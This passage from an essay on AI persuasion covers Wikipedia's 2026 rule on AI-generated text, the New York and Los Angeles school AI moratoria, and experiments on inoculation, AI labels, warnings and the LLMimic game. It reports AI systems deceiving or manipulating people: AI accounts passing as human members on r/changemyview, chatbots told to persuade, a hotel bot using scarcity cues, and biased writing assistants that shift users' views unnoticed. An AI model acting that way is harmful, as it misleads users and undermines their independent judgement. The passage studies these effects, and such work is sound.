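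The rule itself takes little away from members of r/changemyview. They go there for what other people think, and they can ask a chatbot for the best arguments against their opinion at any time, without it pretending to be a member.

### How Wikipedia limits AI-written text

Wikipedia's volunteers also know each other mainly through text, but they can deal with bad contributions without knowing who wrote them. Articles are supposed to rest on published sources, so an editor can remove a sentence that its source doesn't support, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Every change is also public, and the page's history records which account made it, much as everyone in an Amish settlement can see who has bought a car.

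Wikipedia's editors make their own rules through written discussions that others can join. On the English-language site, several attempts at a general rule on AI failed. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), an administrator called Chaotic Enby explained that contributors agreed on the need for change but found the proposals too vague or too rigid. The editors did agree on narrower rules. One, described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, let administrators quickly delete AI-generated articles that met certain criteria. Another, which many editors regarded as a placeholder, prohibited using AI to generate new articles from scratch.

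The number of disputes about AI grew until "editors were being overwhelmed", in the words of one person quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors accepted a broader rule. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the rule.

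The March rule prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, because the resulting text often violates Wikipedia's core policies. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the rule's two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, if they follow separate guidance. According to the rule, models can go beyond what an editor asked for and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

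In both exceptions, the editor has an original to compare with the model's output. An editor who asks for a new article about a medieval bridge can check it only against the sources, and has to read them all to do it properly. By then, the editor has done most of the work of writing the article. Drawing the line here seems better than listing approved products, because the rule will still make sense when the products change. It also allows two of the most useful things a language model can do for an encyclopedia.

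Editors find violations mainly by reading each other's text. Some are obvious, such as an article that still contains the chatbot's remarks to its user or cites a book that doesn't exist. Others show only in the style, which is weaker evidence, and Boing Boing notes that editors also received a warning against witch-hunts. Editors can remove the text, and administrators can delete an article or block an account. These measures do little to deter someone who can open another account, but their main purpose is to remove the text. Speed matters because a chatbot can write an article in a minute, while checking its references may take a volunteer all evening.

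A careful Wikipedia editor could use a model to draft a paragraph, then check every source and adjust the style, and would probably never be caught. That would do much less damage than the deception on r/changemyview, since the claims would be accurate and readers could verify them. But the choice of facts can make even an accurate paragraph one-sided, and a model that chose the facts for a thousand articles could slant them all without inventing anything. Wikipedia requires articles to be neutral, so editors who notice the slant can object to it as they would to an error.

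Such a slant could also spread beyond Wikipedia. In Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, Alex Lum, an Australian administrator who has edited the site for more than 20 years, points out that Google, voice assistants and AI models all rely on Wikipedia's content. A chatbot's mistake might enter an article, and other chatbots might then learn it from there.

The rule covers what editors put into articles but can't control what they think. An editor might ask a chatbot which side is right in a dispute over a politician's biography, then argue for that side in her own words. If many editors did this, their discussions could drift as an Amish congregation's might, but the public record would show only people writing their own comments. A group of about 40 is also small enough that someone with many AI accounts could fake a majority.

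Even so, Wikipedia offers the best evidence among these cases that a community can control a tool without a shared religion. Its members agreed on a detailed rule and kept the uses they valued. They share a product that anyone can inspect and standards for judging it that predate chatbots. A book club or a union local would find the method harder to copy because it has no page history.

### New York and Los Angeles schools

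A school system owns many of the devices its members use, which gives it a power that Wikipedia and Reddit lack. It is also less self-governing, because officials make the rules and the children who must follow them have no vote. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of generative AI, which creates text, images or other content.

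The Los Angeles school district banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York's blocked it the following month. By May 2023, New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The districts' new AI restrictions are broader and last for the 2026–27 school year.

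| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor and the schools chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote |
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| Use by teachers | Allowed for planning, but not for grading | Allowed on district devices |
| Recommendations due | April 2027 | End of the school year |

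New York's first proposal, in March, was a traffic-light system that put almost all student uses in the yellow category and left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly, and the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". Campaigners who wanted a complete ban called the September policy that followed a step in the right direction. But Keri Rodrigues, who leads the National Parents Union, said in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) that officials had promised parents a say and then presented them with a finished policy.

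Administrators in the Los Angeles school district imposed a moratorium on student AI use on their own authority, without the elected school board knowing. They believed that they were acting in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. Under the previous policy, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, describes how board members learned of the change at the first meeting of their committee on AI. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium learned that one was already in place. Nick Melvoin, a board member, didn't object to the policy but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

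The district later decided to survey parents, students and staff about AI, as Yu (2026) reports in *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*. Consulting people after making a rule is not necessarily worse than letting them try something before ruling on it, as the Amish do. A temporary ban gives a district time it would not otherwise have, because AI changes so fast. But a school that has used no AI for a year will have learned little about which uses are worth keeping.

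New York has gone further towards selective adoption. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) sets out five pilot programmes for at most 50,000 high-school students, supervised by trained teachers. One of them, a reading and writing tool called Quill, is limited to 15 minutes a week. All high-school students also take two 45-minute lessons on AI, and those on career courses can use the tools their future jobs may require. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools) exempts the assistive technology that students with disabilities need, and says that they and English learners will keep other necessary tools. Teachers can plan lessons with AI but can't use it to monitor behaviour or decide who moves up a grade.

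The officials mostly cited learning, safety, human contact and children's data as their reasons, and rarely mentioned persuasion. Some of the restrictions would limit it anyway. A chatbot has little chance to argue about religion or politics in a supervised 15-minute session on close reading. New York also prohibits companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade. These products are the most likely to hold the long, repeated and personal conversations that worried the rabbis of Gur.

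To enforce its policy, New York is switching off the AI features in roughly 38 educational products on school devices. If a supplier can't separate the AI from the rest of a product, the district will drop the product. Penalizing a company that wants the district's business is easier than catching individual children. Los Angeles uses software to block AI tools on student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

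Neither method reaches a student's own phone. When the Los Angeles moratorium became public, the district had no policy on personal devices, although it could track students who used AI on their own devices while logged into a school account. A teacher in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) said nearly all his students could already use Google's chatbot on their smartphones. A teenager with a question about her parents' beliefs is more likely to ask it on her phone at night than on a school laptop in a math lesson. The moratoria control how schools use AI much more than what AI says to students.

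This also means the rules only partly remove the trap. A student who would rather write her own essays no longer has to watch classmates use a chatbot in the lesson, but she still competes with those who use one for homework. Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher who now runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that children from richer families will learn to use AI at home, and that poorer children will lose most from a school ban. New York's lessons and pilots address this concern a little for high-school students, but not for younger ones.

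AI is also becoming part of software that schools have used for years. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, says that predictive text, presentation tools and translation may all contain generative AI, and that a school can't simply switch it all off. Google's search page now shows an AI summary by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with it, but Klein (2026) observes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that it is hard to "unsee" an answer. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group calling for caution, thinks it is lazy to conclude that schools shouldn't try to restrict AI. She argues that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products, which is plausible when a district is a large customer.

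Google soon tested that argument by announcing in November 2026 that it would not let schools use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and Los Angeles said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* adds that nobody, including administrators, can turn off the AI in Google's AI search. A district that objects could switch to another search engine or try to negotiate. New York and Los Angeles together have about 1.3 million students, roughly twice the number of people who use kosher phones in Israel, where rabbis won the mobile operators' cooperation. The two districts may therefore have more bargaining power than either has yet used, particularly if they act together.

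## Inoculation: training people to recognise manipulation

Training might help people in situations that rules don't cover, such as when a student is alone with her phone, because they take what they have learned with them. Psychologists have tested one kind of training, called inoculation, in dozens of experiments. They warn people that someone is about to try to persuade them, show them a weak example of the attempt, and explain what is wrong with it, to help them resist real attempts.

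### McGuire's idea

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He began with beliefs that people had never heard challenged, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire thought such beliefs were easy to overturn because people had no practice defending them, much as an animal raised without germs has little resistance to disease. In his experiments, showing people an argument against a belief along with a refutation protected the belief better than giving them more reasons for it.

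Modern versions keep two parts of McGuire's method (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*). The first is a warning, which makes people feel that their view is under threat and motivates them to defend it. The second is a weakened, already refuted version of the misleading argument, which gives them counterarguments to use. A father might use both when his daughter goes to buy a phone contract, by telling her that the salesman will say the offer ends tonight, but that the same offer will almost certainly be there next week.

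McGuire also tested whether refuting some arguments against a belief would protect it from other arguments, an effect researchers call cross-protection. A community would need cross-protection because nobody can predict every argument a chatbot will produce.

If McGuire was right, a community that shields its members from all criticism of a doctrine leaves them poorly prepared to defend it. A yeshiva student whose only link to the outside world is a chatbot on the telephone may never have had to answer the objections he hears from it. But inoculation can protect a false belief as well as a true one. To keep a congregation from accepting a sound argument, a preacher could present a weak version, refute it, and warn that outsiders would soon make similar arguments. This would protect the group's beliefs but make its members worse at judging the argument on its merits.

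### From claims to techniques

At first, researchers inoculated people against particular claims, such as the claim that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. This works only if the trainer knows which claim is coming and can show that it is false, which is often difficult in politics. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017) was an early attempt to expose misleading ways of arguing instead. The same few tricks recur across subjects, so one lesson might protect people against claims that nobody has made yet.

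Roozenbeek and colleagues made five videos on this principle, each about 90 seconds long. They covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, scapegoating, personal attacks and false dilemmas. A false dilemma presents two choices as if there were no others, for example by claiming that a city must either improve its schools or deal with crime. The examples were harmless and funny, and one came from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers avoided real politics because viewers might have become defensive if they felt a video was attacking their side.

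Researchers tested the videos in six experiments with 6,464 Americans, who watched either an inoculation video or an unrelated one about freezer burn. Participants then rated ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in a manipulative or a neutral version. Those who had watched an inoculation video were 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations better at identifying posts that used the technique it explained. These are respectable gains for a minute and a half of training, although participants took the test immediately afterwards.

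### Trials with the public

The same researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Nearly a million American users watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day, some of them saw a headline and a four-option question about which technique it used. The researchers collected 11,432 answers from viewers and 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. Viewers recognised the techniques about 5% more often on average, just short of the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful.

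Each view cost about five cents, so a government might accept a gain of 5% across a whole country. A congregation of 200 could spend much more time on each person and would want a larger gain.

In February 2025, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed a 19-second video advertisement to 375,597 Instagram users in the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 34 (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). The video was an example of prebunking, or inoculating people before they meet misinformation. It warned users about fearmongering, using the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, the researchers asked users to identify the technique in an invented headline, with two answers to choose from.

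The researchers received 806 answers, half of them from people who had watched at least half of the video. Of these viewers, 59.6% correctly answered "emotional manipulation", compared with 38.2% of users who had not seen the video. When the researchers asked again five months later, probably reaching different people from the same two groups, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%. Viewers were also about three times as likely to click on a link to learn more, though they did so only 0.31% of the times they saw the question.

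The result is less impressive than a 21-point gain sounds. With two possible answers, random guessing would have been right half the time, so the viewers did only about ten points better than chance and the comparison group did worse than chance. The two groups also differed in more than whether they had seen the video. Among users shown the advertisement, the researchers tested only the roughly 12% who watched half of it. They drew the comparison group from users born in April, July or October, whether or not those users would have watched such a video.

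People who watch an educational advertisement to the end may already have been better at answering the question. That would also explain why the gap didn't shrink in five months, since a difference that existed before the video wouldn't be expected to fade. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that viewers selected themselves, but suggest that the effect lasted because a single, simple lesson is easy to remember. Both explanations could be partly true.

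The trial that came closest to testing resistance took place just before the American presidential election of November 2024. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, recruited 5,432 registered voters. Most of them talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and about one in nine read an article by the same model. Some participants learned about the rumour that non-citizens were voting in large numbers, or the rumour that voter rolls were full of dead people, and saw it refuted. Others got material on a different subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours.

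The inoculated voters believed the rumours 0.32 points less than the others did, on a scale from 0 to 10. When 4,385 participants answered again shortly after the election, the difference was 0.20 points. These effects would be about 3 and 2 points on the 100-point scale of the British persuasion experiments, where chatbots moved opinion by 9 to 13 points. The comparison is rough because many Americans already had firm partisan views about election fraud. Before the training, Republicans' average belief was about 7 out of 10 and Democrats' was about 2.5.

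Inoculated voters also believed less in the rumours that their own training had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Linegar and colleagues regard this as evidence of cross-protection. Surprisingly, the effect was larger for these rumours than for the ones the training had refuted, perhaps because participants had just read articles promoting the rumours on their own topic, which would have worked against the training. Confidence in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points before the election, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference afterwards. By then Republicans had won, and their confidence had risen sharply with or without the training.

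The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did, though so few people read it that the trial could have missed a small difference. In earlier work, Linegar and colleagues found no evidence that articles written by AI were less effective than those written by people. A community that distrusts chatbots could therefore probably benefit about as much from a leaflet written by its own members.

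### How quickly the protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people on how long inoculation lasts. The experiments tested a text about climate change, a video about emotional language, and Bad News, an online game. Players of Bad News pose as producers of fake news and win followers by using six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. Some participants also received a booster, a second round of training eight or nine days later. The table gives the size of the effects in standard deviations.

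| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, could be chance | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video (final experiment) | 0.30 | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The game had the largest effect at first but lost most of it within nine days. The text's effect lasted longer, possibly because the text dealt with one specific claim, which is easier to remember and recognise than six techniques. Teaching techniques prepares people for arguments that nobody has predicted, but people may forget the techniques sooner.

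The evidence on the video is mixed. In the final experiment its effect was still detectable after 29 days, but Maertens and colleagues also report that without a booster it stopped being detectable within two weeks. The final experiment compared three boosters: a repeat of the original video, a reminder of the threat from misinformation, and a second explanation of how to spot manipulative language, with no warning about the threat. After 29 days, participants who had no booster kept 78% of the original effect, those who had the repeat or the reminder kept about 86%, and those who had the explanation kept all of it. People's memory of the training predicted their performance better than their motivation to resist did. The reminder had no detectable effect on either.

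Threat is important in McGuire's theory, and a warning may still be needed to get people's attention the first time. But these results suggest that repeated alarm does little to maintain the protection. The Haredi emergency meetings about AI consisted largely of alarm. They may have helped to enforce a ban, but a member who wanted to recognise manipulation would probably have gained more from ten minutes of examples.

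Communities that meet every week are well placed to provide refreshers, whereas researchers often struggle to reach the same people twice. The refreshers can be brief, since a short version of the video worked about as well as a long one. Just testing people on what they had learned also seemed to help, and a teacher could do this with a monthly quiz.

### Discernment or suspicion

Suppose that after some training people recognise 80% of manipulative messages, up from 70%. They may have become better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, or only more suspicious of everything. A test that contains only manipulative messages can't show which.

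Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, can separate these possibilities. A hit is a manipulative message that a person correctly calls manipulative, and a false alarm is an honest message that they wrongly call manipulative. The standard measure of discernment, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.842 for 80% and −0.842 for 20%.

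If people have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% before the training, their d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or about 1.37. If those rates rise to 80% and 30% afterwards, their d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, which is the same. They catch more manipulation only because they call more things manipulative, and their discernment has not improved. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 20%, d′ would have risen to about 1.68.

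The difference matters for people who use chatbots, because about 80 of every 100 claims in the 2025 British experiments were accurate. If a listener judged those claims at the rates in the example, the training would lead her to reject two more of the 20 inaccurate claims (16 instead of 14), but also eight more of the 80 accurate ones (24 instead of 16).

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that this was roughly what inoculation games did. They reanalysed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. Players had rated true and false news before and after a game, mostly on a seven-point scale of reliability. Because of the scale, the researchers could use a measure of discernment that makes fewer assumptions than d′. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect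 discrimination. Their measure of bias runs from −1, for calling everything true, to +1, for calling everything false. These are some of their results:

| Group | People | Discernment, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, online players, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 experiment | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Control group, 2020 experiment | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
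| Go Viral!, 2021 experiment | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Control group, 2021 experiment | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Players became clearly more inclined to call news false, but their ability to tell true news from false hardly changed, and in the 2021 experiment the control group improved almost as much. The 2020 experiment shows how earlier researchers could have missed this. *Good News about Bad News* reported an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on ratings of false posts, but left out participants' ratings of three true posts. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) describes how four teams later repeated the experiment with more true posts. Players' belief in the true posts fell as much, or nearly as much, as their belief in the false ones.

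Inoculation researchers replied with a larger analysis, covering 33 experiments and 37,025 participants. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) found that both games and videos helped participants tell reliable from unreliable information, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one form of training also made participants slightly better at identifying false statements against climate action, without making them doubt true ones.

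Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the reply persuasive but cautions that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group, so they may share a flaw that more experiments from the group would not remove. For example, if the false items had unusually obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Stafford also cites an independent study by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, as evidence against inoculation. But they tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, so their results show only that related methods can increase doubt about accurate information.

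The results depend on the choice of headlines, which complicates the case for both sides. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022), the Bad News game lowered the ratings of one set of false headlines but not another. An Indian study with 1,002 participants found a substantial gain in discernment, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the study with 150 Indians and swapped the sets for half of them. Average discernment was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Their study was too small to detect a slight improvement, and each test had only two true headlines. It also found no overall increase in suspicion, so it doesn't support the critics' full argument.

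Some of the suspicion may come from the tests themselves. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, a study's design can increase participants' scepticism. Inoculation researchers helped write the statement, but the point is fair. If six of eight headlines are false, as in the Indian studies, it is reasonable for participants to become warier as the test goes on.

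Inoculation can probably produce some real discernment, though less than its advocates hope, and the case for games is particularly weak. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that Bad News concentrates on what false news looks like and teaches little about honest news. Some of its warning signs, such as polarising language, also occur in reputable newspapers. When other researchers added exercises that told players whether each answer was right, discernment improved slightly, mainly because players became better at recognising real news. A school could therefore train pupils on as many honest examples as manipulative ones, and correct pupils who call an honest example manipulative.

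The Instagram quiz can't show whether users had learned to recognise emotional manipulation or just to call everything manipulative, because its only headline was manipulative and either habit would have produced the correct answer. The increase from 38.2% to 59.6% is a rise of about 0.54 in z(hits). If 20% of untrained users would have called an honest headline manipulative, a rise to 38% among the viewers would cancel the whole gain in discernment. The quiz didn't measure this. The YouTube test had the same weakness, although its four possible answers made it harder to answer correctly through suspicion alone.

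The election trial also asked only about false rumours, but inoculated participants became more confident in the national vote, at least for a while. That would not have happened if inoculation had made them suspicious of everything. They might still have dismissed an accurate report of a mistake in the voter rolls, which the trial did not test.

### From a quiz to a conversation

People with better discernment may not use it outside a test. In the experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the videos had their largest effects when participants had to say whether a post used the technique they had just learned about. The videos had less effect on which posts people trusted (0.10 to 0.44 standard deviations) and less still on which they were willing to share (0.10 to 0.34). People can recognise that a post uses fear to persuade them and still believe it, sometimes correctly, because the danger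 it describes may be real.

Few researchers have measured what people do after the training. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) reviews 42 studies, of which 35 tested people immediately and only eight measured whether they became more discerning about what they intended to share. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, measured behaviour in two advertising campaigns that targeted 967,640 users on Twitter, now X. They expected users who saw an inoculation video to engage less with negative emotional posts and to share less from unreliable sources, but they detected neither change. This is weaker evidence than the number of users suggests, because many people targeted by an advertisement never watch it. Still, nobody has shown a change in sharing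 on a real platform to match the gains in the quizzes.

A conversation with a chatbot differs even more from the quiz, because the quiz tells people to look for a trick in one sentence, while someone who asks a chatbot about a medical treatment or a point of doctrine is looking for an answer. There may also be no trick to recognise. The British chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied many claims, a method that none of the five videos covers, and manipulative techniques added little to the DeepMind model's influence on policy views.

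The older method of refuting particular claims may suit a community better, at least for the beliefs it cares about most. In the election trial, participants read the actual arguments in real articles, and the training still reduced their belief. A church could likewise prepare its members for the half-dozen objections to its teaching they are most likely to hear. But a chatbot can answer the church's refutation, or offer a new objection when the old one fails. The articles in the trial could do neither, so the trial doesn't show how well the training would work against a chatbot.

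## Whether training and warnings work against a chatbot

Suppose a shop steward asks a chatbot whether her union should accept a pay offer, and it answers with 20 calm, specific claims about inflation and recent settlements. A prebunking lesson on how to spot fear-mongering or scapegoating won't help her find the inaccurate claims. Even if she finds them, the accurate ones may all favour the same side.

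It might help her more to know that somebody can instruct a chatbot to take a side, and that it will then choose facts that support that side. Researchers have tried to teach people this with methods ranging from a one-line label to a 15-minute game.

### Labels

The simplest measure is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as paying college athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label had no detectable effect compared with no label (0.1 points, plus or minus just under 2), although nearly 95%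 of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

Calling the model an expert may have reassured people, so a blunter label might work better. But Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that people find a logical, factual message credible whoever wrote it. If so, labels will be least effective against the style of persuasion chatbots use most.

Other research is less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several studies in which people rated a message lower if they thought an AI had written it. In one of those studies, though, participants considered an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Studies of conversations also conflict. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ballot and colleagues found that talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy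 theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. Tomaino's debate studies pointed the other way. The Debrief reports on research in which disclosing that an AI was involved made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

An AI label is little use to someone who has opened a chatbot on purpose, because they already know it is an AI. It is more useful where people can mistake a machine for a person, as they did on r/changemyview.

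### Warnings

A warning can go further than a label by explaining what the AI might do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning only a few sentences long. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a model instructed to change their views. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with a model that used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions.

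Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. This reduction did not vary significantly between topics or between factual and emotional appeals. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable extra benefit.

The 48% may overstate the effect a little. It is an average of percentage reductions, and unwarned participants moved much further in some tests than in others. In points, the warnings reduced movement by about 2, compared with an average movement of 8.4 among unwarned participants, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. A reduction of between a quarter and a half is still a lot for a one-paragraph warning that anybody can copy onto a login page. Slowing an AI to human speed and shortening its messages reduced movement by about 30%, but made the AI much less useful.

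Participants read the warning just before the conversation and answered questions just after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether the warning would have any effect on people who had already seen it many times. Some people may also have reported less change because they could tell from the warning what the researchers were interested in. The first experiment partly guards against this, since one of its five measures was a choice between two organisations that might receive a $100 donation.

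The AI in both experiments always tried to change the participant's mind, so the results don't show whether a warned person would still listen to an AI that was being fair. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. That is encouraging, but people can keep trusting AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument from the chatbot they are using.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how a warning affects people when the AI is right. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, then tried to correct the belief. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first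 read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% reversed their view without the warning and 22% with it.

The warned participants wrote more and argued more. Defenders of independent judgement would want that response if the AI were misleading people, but here it made participants keep more of their mistakes.

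This warning was more hostile than Orchinik and Rand's. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tried a milder message, about biases that AI companies try to fix, and it weakened the correction significantly less than the partisan warnings did. A community's choice of words could therefore matter a great deal. A preacher who tells his congregation that chatbots are hostile to their faith gives them something close to the partisan warning. It may help them resist an argument against a doctrine, but some of them will probably also argue with the chatbot when it gives correct advice about their blood pressure tablets.

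Warnings can also fail completely. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had people write about social issues with an AI whose suggested sentence completions favoured one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, the writers' attitudes moved towards that side. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people of the bias before the task or told them about it afterwards, "and nothing helped". Most participants hadn't noticed the bias or any change in their own views.

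Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes the shift to users effectively writing the biased view themselves, because writing something can change what a person believes. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase in a parish newsletter has no opponent to argue with, as she would in a conversation. She sees only her own paragraph, which seems to express what she thinks.

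### Playing the part of a language model

LLMimic is a game designed to give people a better understanding of language models than a warning can. Fan, Ge and colleagues tested it on 274 American adults in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026). Players act as a model in training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Along the way, they see how a model picks up stereotypes, write a persuasive message about losing weight, and learn how an AI can use emotion and personal details to persuade. The game takes about 15 minutes. The control group watched a video on the history of AI.

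Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third helped book a hotel in New York while promoting certain hotels as "featured".

| What the chatbot wanted | Agreed, without LLMimic | Agreed, with LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no particular cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
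| The choice of a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All participants | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues report that LLMimic cut the odds of being persuaded by 42% (an odds ratio of 0.58), after adjusting for differences such as education and experience with AI. The number of people persuaded falls by less than 42%, because the odds are the number persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. For example, if a chatbot persuades 60 people out of 100, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.58 gives 0.87, which corresponds to about 47 people out of 100, a drop of a little over a fifth.

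The evidence for even this reduction is weak. If LLMimic had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time, just under the conventional 5% cutoff. In a second analysis by Fan and colleagues, that figure rose to 5.3%. The margin of error on the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the training could reduce the odds by two-thirds or by almost nothing. None of the three scenarios showed a significant effect alone. Participants also knew that the money was imaginary, and they met the chatbot in the same session as the training, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week.

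Fan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement fell for the honest charity as well as for the dubious solicitor, which looks like general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. Among participants who agreed to pay, the trained ones gave more to the charity and less to the solicitor than the untrained ones did. Averaged over everyone, including people who gave nothing, the trained group gave about $50 to the charity and $11 to the solicitor, while the untrained group gave about $47 and $20. However, only 11 people in each group paid the solicitor anything, so two or three generous people could have produced this pattern.

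The result for the hotel chatbot is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues class the chatbot as ethical, but by their own analysis it often used selective information and suggestions of scarcity, so trained participants may have been right to resist it. However, they rated it as more truthful and more persuasive than untrained participants did, and you would expect lower ratings if they had recognized these tactics.

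It's also unclear how LLMimic worked, if it did. Players rated their own understanding of AI more highly afterwards, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The two groups hardly differed in how well they thought they could notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions. A school adapting the game would therefore not know which part to keep. Fan and colleagues also didn't test whether the game helps against a chatbot with 37 claims about a political issue.

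### Learning from being fooled

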